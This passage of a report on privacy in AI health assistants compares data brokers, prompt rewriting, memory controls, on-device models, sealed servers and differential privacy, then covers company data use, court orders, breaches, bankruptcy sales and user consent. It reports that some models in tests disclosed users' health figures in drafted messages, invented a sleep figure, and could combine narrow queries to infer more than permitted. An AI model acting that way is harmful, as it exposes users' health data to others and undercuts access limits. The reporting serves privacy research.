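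Dana's sleep question was one of the few on which the broker had no advantage. Models answered it correctly 92% of the time with the broker and 96% with the whole record, a difference that could be chance. In four of the seven errors, the model went on to request the nightly figures, received seven nights of more than six hours each, and still answered yes.

Sending the whole record gave the model 12.5 times as much health data as the broker did. Open tools sent slightly less than the broker, because models usually fetched only the data needed to answer. But a model with open tools can fetch the rest of the record if a request leads it to, while the broker blocks that access.

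The privacy test had four scenarios. In one, a user asked a sleep-coaching assistant about changes in weight and resting heart rate before a doctor's visit. The assistant disclosed those figures in 81% of runs with the whole record, 52% with open tools and none with the broker. In another, the user wanted a message asking a manager to move a meeting because of poor sleep. Drafts disclosed actual sleep figures or other measurements in 41% of runs with the whole record and 35% with open tools. The broker's only leak in 300 runs was a draft saying the user had slept "about 5 hours", a number the model had made up.

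That result was close to guaranteed, since in every scenario the gate withheld all the figures that counted as leaks. It confirms that the gate works, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is allowed to have a figure and must judge where to use it. Some of the leaks were also harmless. A sleep coach exceeds its role when it tells Dana her weight, but she already knew it. Nearly all the leaks came from the six models that anyone can download. The three commercial models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any design.

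On PHIA, the broker reduced accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 65% with the whole record to 45%, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 67% to 52%. The most common cause was that the gate released too little. Many questions required a count of the nights that met some condition, but the gate sent only a yes or no because that was the lowest level for this type of calculation. This happened in 191 of the 1,080 runs. In another 108, the planner requested heart rate when the grant covered only resting heart rate, and the gate rejected the request without indicating that resting heart rate was available. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an answer that falls short of the question is unhelpful and should not count as minimal.

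The broker also cannot answer more than half of PHIA's 4,000 questions, because it leaves out medians and several other calculations. The 84% in the table therefore partly reflects lost answers. A model with the whole record could in principle have worked out 26 of the 60 out-of-range questions in the test.

The researchers then changed the broker so that it releases counts when a question asks for them and suggests a permitted measurement when it refuses one. On new PHIA questions, the six downloadable models averaged 55% with either the broker or the whole record. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher with the broker (60% against 45%), but the stronger gpt-oss-120b scored lower (52% against 70%). The broker still trailed the whole record, 40% to 47%, when answers were marked against PHIA's own key, which defines some time periods and sleep measures differently from the questions' wording. This round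 did not include the commercial models, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 20-point loss has shrunk.

Since the same people built the broker and wrote the marking rules for the main test, an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence. They did publish their code, register the later changes before testing them, and report results unfavorable to their product.

Even with a perfect broker, users must still trust others with their data. The broker's operator holds the complete record, the company that hosts the planner receives every question, and the assistant's company can keep every packet. The assistant can also combine small answers to learn more than any one of them reveals. If it asks whether Dana slept under six hours, then under five and a half, then under five, it will soon have a good estimate of Dana's sleep. The gate can limit the number of packets per day, but the study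 did not test that limit.

### Rewriting the question

A broker controls stored data but not what Dana types. To address this, Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if the prediction is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general request for strategies to quit.

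The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o judged the rewritten messages less personal in 94% of cases with one version of the tool and in all cases with another. Two of the researchers compared ChatGPT's replies and found that the rewritten messages kept their usefulness 87% to 91% of the time.

The test was small and measured only a narrow kind of privacy. GPT-4o assessed whether the wording tied a fact to the user, not whether a company could still infer it. The rewritten question still comes from the same account, and someone who asks for nut-free, low-carbohydrate suppers every evening reveals a good deal even if the questions never mention them. The rewriting models were also too large for most phones and ran on the researchers' servers, so an ordinary user of such a service would have to send the original message to whoever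 runs it.

Rewriting a message can also remove a fact the assistant needs to answer safely. If the girl recovering from anorexia in Kempermann and colleagues' example mentioned her illness, a tool that changed her message to "How can someone lose weight?" would protect her privacy, but the assistant would still give her the dangerous plan. Dana's allergy is easier to handle, because a request for "a recipe without nuts" includes the restriction without mentioning Dana.

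### Controls over what an assistant saves

Zaman and Hoque propose letting users choose which kinds of facts an assistant may remember. Dana could let it save her preferred recipe format but not her diagnoses, finances or location. Whenever it saved a health fact, it would show a short notice in the conversation, such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit the entry. If it saved "avoids gluten" because Dana had asked for gluten-free recipes for a guest, she could delete the entry right away, before it affected her own meals.

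Zaman and Hoque did not build or test these controls. Claude's opt-in setting for sensitive memories is fairly similar, but it covers health, religion and other sensitive subjects together.

With memory controls by category, a user who blocked health memories would also stop the assistant from remembering their allergies. Separate settings for allergies, diagnoses and medicines would fix this, but they would make the menu longer and fewer people would finish it. The controls also apply only to memory, so they don't remove the original message from the chat history or stop the software from fetching a connected record.

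### Keeping the data on the user's device

If the model runs on Dana's own phone, neither her question nor her profile has to reach the assistant's company. The company can't misuse conversations it never received, and a court can't order it to hand them over. Zaman and Hoque propose two ideas, neither of which they tested. They recommend local models for symptom checks and wellness tracking. They also suggest that a small program on the phone could replace names, places and conditions with placeholders before the message goes to a larger model elsewhere.

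The main drawback is that models small enough to run on a phone are less capable. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding personal facts raised the safety score of the small DeepSeek-7B only about half as much as it raised GPT-4o's. A weaker model may therefore make poor use of Dana's facts, even if it receives all of them in complete privacy.

The AskWearables results are more encouraging for simple questions. Gemma 4 26B, which uses about four billion of its parameters at a time, answered 78% of the main test correctly with the whole record and 99% with the broker. Most of the gain came from runs in which the model had used up its text allowance on the long record. The study ran Gemma on a cloud server, but a well-equipped home computer could run a model of that size. A small model may be good enough to report on someone's sleep if tested code does the calculations. The results don't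 cover harder tasks, such as checking a new medicine against a list of foods.

A local model can still leak health information. If it mentions Dana's metformin in an email it drafts to the caterer, the caterer will read about it.

### Sealed servers

Confidential computing aims to let a company run a large model on its servers while keeping some of the privacy of a local one. The processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts its memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine and by the company's own administrators. In a check called attestation, the server sends Dana's phone a signed fingerprint of the software running in that area. The phone compares the fingerprint with a published list and sends her data only if it matches.

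Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses closely related methods to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

The model doesn't have to change, so accuracy shouldn't suffer. But this approach needs special hardware, runs somewhat slower, and is harder to engineer. The user also has to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspects the published software. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that broke such protections on widely used Intel and AMD server processors. Both required physical access to the machine, which a remote attacker lacks but a data centre's staff may have.

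Confidential computing hides Dana's data from people but not from the model. Her whole profile can still enter the model's context, and the model can still put it in an email. Long-term memory adds another problem because the profile has to be stored between conversations. If the company holds the key to that storage, its staff may be able to read the data that the protected area hid from them.

### Learning from many people without collecting their records

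Federated learning with differential privacy protects people whose data help train a model. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model, which the server averages with those from many other phones. These changes can still reveal something about an individual, so differential privacy limits the size of each person's contribution and adds random noise.

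Differential privacy states how much protection the noise provides. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that are identical except that one includes Dana. A training method *M* satisfies the standard if, for every possible set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less difference Dana's data can make. With ε at 0.1, including her data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and with ε at 1, about 2.7 times. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

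More noise gives more privacy but a less accurate model. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained with differential privacy, though not on people's phones. Google judged that models trained this way are about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

The technique could suit a company that wants to learn from millions of people's watches, as Google's researchers did with SensorFM. It does little for Dana when she asks a question, because her allergy still has to reach the model that answers. It also doesn't prevent inferences about her. A model that learns from other people that buying a container for used needles suggests diabetes can apply that pattern to Dana even if she never contributed any data. The makers of the five assistants launched in early 2026 had also promised not to train on health data at all, so the technique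 would guard against a use they had already ruled out.

### The designs compared

A product could combine several of these designs. For example, Dana's phone could store her profile and run the gate, while a larger model on a sealed server wrote the recipe from a short packet. The drawbacks in the table are based on the tests above where there are figures, and are otherwise inferred from how each design works.

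| Design | What it hides | From whom | Cost in accuracy or convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be discreet | Some of the facts that don't belong in a message | The message's recipient | Messages also lose facts that the recipient needs |
| Selecting memories for each question | Memories that seem unrelated | The model | Failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27% with a language model as selector, and from 20% to 97% with a strict similarity score |
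| A broker such as AskWearables | Everything except a computed answer | The assistant's model and its company, but not the broker's operator | Weaker models gained accuracy on simple questions; GPT-6.2 Astra lost 20 points on PHIA, and its typical response time in the main test rose from 3.0 to 6.5 seconds |
| Rewriting questions (Attribution Shield) | The stated link between a fact and the user | The assistant's company, in part | 9% to 13% of rewritten questions lost some usefulness; a rewrite can drop a fact that safe advice depends on |
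| Memory controls by category, with instant notices | Kinds of facts that the user has blocked | The model, in later conversations | Blocking health facts also blocks allergies; more settings and interruptions |
| A model on the user's device | The question and the profile | The assistant's company, and anyone who could obtain data from it | A less capable model, and a device powerful enough to run it |
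| Confidential computing | The question and the profile while the model is working | The company's staff and the server's host, but not the model | Little or no loss of accuracy; special hardware and some delay |
| Federated learning with differential privacy | One person's contribution to training | The company, and anyone who uses the finished model | A less accurate model; no protection for the questions people ask it |

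## What can companies and outsiders do with the profile?

Good software can keep most of Dana's profile away from the model, but the profile usually stays on a company's servers. The company can learn from it or use it to sell her things, and outsiders may get hold of it through a court order, a break-in or a takeover. Companies have made promises about several of these uses, but most of the promises protect the records a user connects better than the facts a user types.

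### Training and analysis

Language models sometimes memorise unusual passages from their training text and repeat them to other people. A company that trained a model on Dana's conversations could therefore expose them by accident.

OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, on connected medical records or Apple Health data. The promise also covers conversations that use such data, whatever training setting the user has chosen. OpenAI can train on all other conversations unless the user has switched that setting off. For example, OpenAI won't train on Dana's conversation if ChatGPT looks up her HbA1c result in her hospital record, but it may if she types the result herself. Most people still type their health information into chatbots, so the weaker rule probably applies to most health conversations.

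Christakis argues that the promise is narrower than it appears, even for connected data. It doesn't necessarily rule out product analytics, quality improvement or aggregate research, and a company can change its privacy policy at any time. OpenAI could count how many people with diabetes ask about fasting, for example. That count is unlikely to hurt Dana, but nobody outside the company can check how far the analysis goes. Christakis found no independent verification of the privacy rules for any of the five products.

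Amazon says it trains its Health AI models on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information". In its example, several patients ask about medicines that interact, and the company uses the pattern, without their names, to improve later answers. These patterns come from patients' conversations, so the practice is hard to describe as "no training", although Christakis counts Amazon among the companies that promise not to train on health data.

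The risk depends on what counts as a pattern, which Amazon does not define. The observation that people on metformin often ask about alcohol reveals nothing about Dana, but a whole conversation with her name removed would still reveal a good deal, including her fasts, her nut allergy and her father's heart disease.

Amazon's clinics and pharmacy also use patients' health information to run the business. Amazon's examples are stocking a pharmacy to match local prescriptions and deciding how many clinicians an office needs. Its legal notice allows such uses without the patient's written authorisation. Any large clinic has to do some of this, and it exposes patients much less than letting a stranger read Dana's chats.

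People may be reading some chats, however. Christakis found that four of the five products described limits on human access vaguely or not at all. In a proposed class action from September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven and concerns ChatGPT conversations in general. In an earlier privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

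### Advertising and sales

An advertiser can benefit from Dana's profile without having a copy of it. The assistant's company can choose which adverts she sees and keep the data to itself, so it can target adverts without breaking a promise never to sell data. The advertiser may still learn something about her if she clicks. If a maker of glucose monitors pays to reach only people with diabetes, anyone who clicks on the advert has probably revealed a diagnosis.

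OpenAI sells advertising on ChatGPT, and Christakis notes that personalisation is on by default. OpenAI announced in July that it would not use connected health data to target ads, but this promise has the same limits as the one about training.

| What OpenAI holds | Training foundation models | Targeting adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Connected medical records and Apple Health data | Ruled out | Ruled out |
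| A conversation that uses connected data | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A health conversation without connected data | Depends on the user's ordinary setting | Outside the health promise |
| A memory saved from a health conversation | Not stated | Not stated |

For the third row, Dana has to rely on OpenAI's general advertising rules. The last row matters because ChatGPT can save a memory from a conversation about her HbA1c. OpenAI has promised not to use that conversation to target adverts, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the promise also covers the memory.

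When ChatGPT Health appeared in January, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argued that the separation between health data and ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight" (The Record, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*). Since July, users have been able to let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, so the separation now depends on software that tracks where each fact came from.

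Data can also reach advertisers through tracking code, which website owners install to measure visits or advertising. The code can send details of a visit to a company such as Meta or Google, which may recognise the visitor from a logged-in account. ClawBeat's *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Chats, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) summarises a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of exposing users' queries to both companies this way, including the plaintiff's questions about health and diet. The accusation is unproven, and ClawBeat is a weak source because the article's headline describes a different complaint from its text. But the method is common enough that US regulators have brought cases against health apps over it.

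Amazon can profit from a health question without any outside advertiser. Health AI can recommend health products from Amazon's shop when a user asks for them, arrange a visit with One Medical, and help renew a prescription, which the user can choose to fill at Amazon Pharmacy. Eligible members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, get up to five free consultations by message for more than 30 conditions, including pink eye and hair loss. Further consultations cost $29 each.

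Amazon promises not to use protected health information from One Medical or Amazon Pharmacy for Amazon Ads or for marketing "general merchandise" in its main shop. That wording may still allow Amazon to use the information to market health products and clinic visits. Amazon also doesn't mention ordinary purchases in the promise. If Dana buys a blood pressure monitor from the main shop, Health AI can use that fact, but Amazon first collected it as shopping data.

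Sending someone to a clinician is often good, cautious advice, but Amazon may earn money from the referral, and Dana can't tell from the reply whether a doctor with no financial stake would have made it. Amazon tested Health AI for clinical safety before launch, but it hasn't reported whether the assistant refers people more often than necessary.

A referral also creates records that are harder to erase. Amazon does not automatically add conversations with the assistant to a patient's medical record. But once Dana sees a clinician, the law requires the company to keep some information, such as visit notes and prescriptions, even if she asks the company to delete it.

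Perplexity and Anthropic limit their health features to paying customers, according to Christakis. This gives them less reason to make money from the data, although a company can both charge for subscriptions and sell advertising.

### Courts and police

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a chatbot company's stored conversations count as documents. The users who had those conversations may have nothing to do with the dispute.

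The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case* recounts. OpenAI objected that this raised privacy concerns for its users, but Law360 reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. While the order was in force, OpenAI had to keep the logs of conversations even if users deleted them.

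The publishers also wanted to see the logs. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers, but Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million chats in full. Stein upheld the order (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*) on 5 January 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against copying protected texts (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*).

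According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations at random from December 2022 to November 2024, and the demand did not affect its business and education customers. The conversations all predate ChatGPT Health, so none used a medical record connected through it, but many must still contain health questions. If only one in 20 did, the publishers would receive a million conversations about health.

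Producing a whole sample is arguably justified, because a search for copied articles can't show how often ChatGPT answers without copying. OpenAI also removed identifying details first, and Wang found that it had not shown why this "exhaustive de-identification" and the existing court orders were inadequate to protect users. The publishers' lawyers have no obvious interest in individual users' health, so the harm to a typical user is probably small. But a user whose story is unusual enough may still be recognisable from indirect clues, even without a name.

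Courts can also demand one person's conversations. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Canada, with most of the redactions removed. OpenAI had tried to keep them confidential. The public interest was exceptional because eight victims died in the shooting.

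Health data could matter in more ordinary disputes. If Dana sought compensation for a back injury, the other side might ask for her watch readings and her conversations about evening walks.

In January, Crawford complained that OpenAI had not explained how it would decide when to give health data to law enforcement, or whether it would tell the user. Crawford urged particular caution with reproductive health. Where the law restricts abortion, prosecutors might be interested in a food diary that suggests a pregnancy and then shows the user having wine and raw fish again before a baby would be due, although the diary would look the same after a miscarriage.

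Encryption in storage doesn't prevent any of this. It stops someone who steals a disk from reading the files without the key, but the company must be able to decrypt Dana's records because its software has to put them into the model's context. A court can therefore order the company to produce readable copies. OpenAI adds further encryption to connected health data, which may make theft harder, but Christakis found that none of the five products had encryption strong enough to limit the company's own access to readable health conversations.

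Storing less data protects users better. Copilot Health does not keep connected records, so a court can demand less from Microsoft, although a saved conversation might still quote those records. If Dana kept everything on her phone, a court would have to address its order to her, so she would at least know about it.

### Breaches

An intruder can reach Dana's records without breaking into the assistant's company. Christakis warns that intermediaries such as HealthEx, b.well and Terra API each add a point of vulnerability. At launch, HealthEx and b.well each supplied two of the five products, so a weakness in either could affect users of rival assistants.

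Outsiders have little information for judging these risks. All five companies mention encryption in storage and in transit, but Christakis found that none had published a detailed description of its security.

The DNA-testing company 23andMe had one of the largest breaches at a consumer health service. The 2023 breach exposed personal information about nearly 7 million users, and California sued over it in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Bankruptcy Judge to Rule on California Data Breach Suit* (2026). The intruders used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts. They then reached the other users' information through a feature that lets customers find their relatives.

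Health assistants have no such feature, but an attacker with a user's reused password could still open the whole profile, including notes about the user's family. Amazon requires two-step authentication for its health profiles, which makes this attack much harder.

Attackers also target food-logging services. In 2018 an intruder took usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords from about 150 million MyFitnessPal accounts. Under Armour, which then owned the app, did not list food diaries among the stolen data. If a year of someone's meal records were stolen, they would remain revealing long after that person had changed their password.

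Conversations can also become public without a hack. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link after ticking a box to make them discoverable. Many users probably did not understand what the box did. OpenAI removed the option.

### When the company is sold

A company's privacy promises may not bind whoever buys it. Character.AI, a chat service with artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Some of its characters posed as therapists and physicians, and users told them about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, although the service was not a health assistant.

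Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. It also included IP addresses, location-related metadata and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as The Next Web's *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI's plan to auction users' chats* (2026) notes. The company nevertheless argued that the policy permitted it to transfer their data. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), 39 states, the District of Columbia and a Justice Department official wanted the judge to bring in a privacy ombudsman, who would have given the court advice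 about selling the data. The judge encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million in cash. It was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on moving the chats without further consent from users, and that Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

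On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. They argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and minors' chats. They also warned that the buyer could resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

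Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to "a data buyer" and said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which meets part of the states' demand, but adults' chats about eating disorders would still move. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no binding limit on what the buyer may do with those chats. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

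The closest precedent in health is 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data from 15 million people. More than 30 states objected to the sale. On 27 June a judge approved a $305 million purchase by TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that the company's founder, Anne Wojcicki, created. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*, the judge found that customers did not have to give affirmative consent, and rejected the privacy ombudsman's recommendations.

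The judge who approved the sale of 23andMe called it "a sale of customer data only in a technical sense", according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). A lawyer for Oregon, one of the states that had sued, was satisfied because the privacy policies, cybersecurity protections and management would stay the same. Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025) reports that the judge also noted that customers could still delete their data at any time. California dropped one appeal in August 2025, but *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says* (Geoghegan, 2025) reports that the state asked a federal judge in September to undo the sale.

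Those reasons would be much weaker for a deal like the first Character.AI contract, which didn't require keeping the old privacy policy or letting users delete their data. Dana should delete her data before a sale closes, while the company that made the promises still has to keep them.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to auction health data in a bankruptcy. The risk is greater at smaller firms that handle the same data, such as start-ups that fetch records or log meals. Data can also change hands in a takeover. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, and people who had given their sleep and exercise readings to an independent company now find them in the Google Health app.

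### Insurers, employers and data brokers

None of the lawsuits, breaches and sales described here involves an insurer or employer using an assistant's profile against someone, or a data broker selling one. People often worry that an insurer will raise their premium or an employer will reject them because of something they told a chatbot. For now, the argument for that risk is based on how such data could reach insurers and employers, and on what has happened with other kinds of data.

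If an app or a later owner sold dietary profiles to a broker, they could reach insurers, as driving data allegedly did. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data about drivers' habits, such as hard braking and late-night driving, to firms that compile reports on consumers. According to the commission, insurers used the reports to set prices and refuse cover. Many drivers had not understood that they were sharing anything with an insurer. Dietary profiles sold this way could also include health conditions that the app had inferred, some of them wrongly.

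Insurers can also get health data directly from their customers. The American life insurer John Hancock offers discounts to people who share fitness-tracker readings. An insurer could make a similar offer for food logs, and a customer who needed the discount might feel unable to refuse. Amazon Pharmacy may already give a health plan a patient's information to check whether the plan covers a medicine. This is not evidence of misuse, because pharmacies do it routinely so that patients can get medicines at the insured price.

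On some business plans, a company that pays for its employees' ChatGPT accounts can retrieve their conversations for compliance purposes. If Dana used her work account to ask about metformin and night shifts, her employer might be able to read the question without buying anything from a broker. She could avoid this by using a personal account, if she knew that her work account was not private.

Amazon promises not to sell customers' personal data, which rules out the most direct way for a data broker to get it. Character.AI made a similar promise before it went bankrupt, so such a promise is more reassuring from a company that is not for sale.

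This kind of harm would be hard to detect. Job applicants who don't get an interview rarely learn why, and Dana could hardly trace a rejection to a saved note about her blood sugar.

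## Can people give meaningful consent to this use of their data?

Companies can defend much of what they do with Dana's profile by saying that she agreed to it. The value of her agreement depends on four conditions that lawyers and medical ethicists commonly attach to consent. She must understand what will happen to her data (informed), agree to a particular use rather than to anything the company later thinks of (specific), be able to refuse without a serious penalty (free), and be able to change her mind afterwards (revocable). When a company relies on consent to use health data, EU law also requires that consent to be explicit.

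### What Dana agrees to when she signs up

To connect her records to ChatGPT, Dana opens the Health page, selects "Get started", goes through a screen of privacy information and signs in to her hospital's portal. Her records then begin to sync. ChatGPT asks her to check its lists of her conditions and medicines and add any illnesses in her family.

By default, ChatGPT still asks before it uses the records in a reply. When Dana asks about a recent blood test, a prompt lets her allow access once or always. If she chooses "always", ChatGPT stops asking in later conversations too, although she can turn the prompts back on in the settings.

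The one-time permission is fairly specific, because Dana gives it with a particular question in mind. But the prompt covers the whole Health app, and OpenAI's announcement describes no way to share only her blood tests for that reply. Details from the conversation can also stay in the assistant's memory unless she has turned memory off or is using a temporary chat. Choosing "Always" gives much broader permission, since it covers questions she hasn't thought of yet, such as where to eat on holiday.

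Consent to training is weaker still, because companies often assume it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers and concluded that all six trained on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, that conclusion relied on a notice in the chatbot, because the company's privacy policy did not mention training. Business customers were usually excluded unless they opted in. OpenAI labelled its consumer setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues describe as an appeal to guilt. Most people never change a default, so leaving the setting on is weak evidence of what a user wants.

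### What users understand

King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to learn how the six developers handled chats. They needed six for OpenAI alone, including four pages of frequently asked questions, and some important facts were missing from the main privacy policy. The policies date from May 2025, and OpenAI has since added a separate notice for health data. Dana is unlikely to piece together information from this many documents before asking the assistant about supper.

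For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. All 18 were unsure about some part of how the companies handled their data. Their ideas about how to delete a conversation included closing the browser and telling the chatbot to delete it. Only three had used the privacy and security settings.

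They protected themselves mainly by saying less. Fifteen had deliberately withheld details such as their name or age, and one had decided not to ask about miscarriage. Withholding a name does little harm, but a user who hides a pregnancy or a medicine may get unsafe advice.

Some people also wrongly believe the law protects them. The main American medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), generally covers healthcare providers, health plans and the companies that work for them. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), seven of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health thought HIPAA or similar rules governed their conversations. Seventeen had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used their data. People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told chatbots things they would not tell another person,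 partly because the conversation felt private.

Interviews with about 20 people can reveal a misunderstanding but not how common it is. Four American surveys from 2026 give a broader picture. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 34% of whom used chatbots for health. The health policy organisation KFF surveyed the general public, and AARP, which represents older Americans, surveyed 1,031 people aged 50 and over. CyberInsider reported on a survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products and so has an interest in the answers.

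| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | People who use chatbots for health | 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% somewhat comfortable and 26% not comfortable |
| KFF | The general public | 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools |
| AARP | People aged 50 and over | 69% were not comfortable sharing health information with a health-specific AI tool; 57% were unsure who would have access to it |
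| CyberInsider, on DuckDuckGo's survey | DuckDuckGo's respondents | 53% did not know, or were unsure, that companies may train on chats; 25% knew that courts or police might obtain them |

Kikuchi and colleagues asked only people who already used chatbots for health, while AARP included people who used no AI at all, so the 26% and the 69% don't conflict. AARP also found that 34% of its respondents thought a tool describing itself as "HIPAA compliant" must be subject to rules that keep their information confidential. A company can use that phrase even if HIPAA doesn't apply to it, so the label may reassure people without protecting them.

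Many people share medical information with AI even though they worry about its privacy. KFF found that 41% of those who used AI for health information had uploaded something like a test result or a doctor's note, and 65% of people who had shared medical information were concerned about its privacy. Those who were concerned may have decided the answer was worth the risk, or felt they had no better option.

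### How free the choice is

Dana is free to refuse in the sense that she can ask ChatGPT health questions without connecting any data. But if she types in her results instead, OpenAI's ban on using connected data for training doesn't cover them.

Cost also limits people's choice. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not afford one. According to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), KFF found that younger and lower-income people were more likely to say they had turned to AI because they could not afford a provider or had trouble getting care.

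This pressure doesn't make their consent worthless. Patients agree to surgery under much greater pressure, and taking the assistant away would leave someone who can't afford a doctor with less help. But the pressure does weaken the company's case for adding terms that aren't needed to provide the advice. A person who needs a blood test explained can't easily bargain over whether the company may also use the conversation for training.

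### Changing one's mind

If Dana disconnects her hospital, OpenAI deletes its synced copy within 30 days, but results quoted in old chats stay until she deletes those chats. To withdraw completely, she would also have to find every chat that mentions her results and delete any memories separately. Disconnecting the hospital takes a minute, but finding the chats after a year of questions about food could take an evening.

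Fifteen of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep copies of conversations that users had deleted. They were partly right. King and colleagues found that every developer appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. In 2025, a court also ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted.

Withdrawing consent is even harder once a person's data has been used to train a model. In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, Liu and Liu (2026) point out that no one can yet reliably remove a person's information from a trained model and verify its removal. They want companies to disclose this when they ask for consent, and to leave sensitive health conversations out of training unless the user explicitly agrees.

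The terms can also change after Dana accepts them, because ChatGPT "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises", as Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the American advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, told The Record in January. Regulators can punish a company that breaks its public promises, but those promises give Dana little protection against a new policy that she accepts without reading.

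### What people want when they can see more

Even a user who reads every policy can't know what a model will infer from her messages. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built software that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and draws further conclusions from them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated 215 of these inferences about themselves. Each person chose six that stood out, and the software added those it classified as most sensitive.

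Most people were more curious than upset. Their average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (1.74) than with intrusive ones they had expected (3.17). Only 12 inferences were intrusive but expected, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but it suggests that people might mind less if they knew in advance what a model could infer.

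Who would use the inference mattered too.

| Who would use the inference, and for what | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose relevant adverts | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

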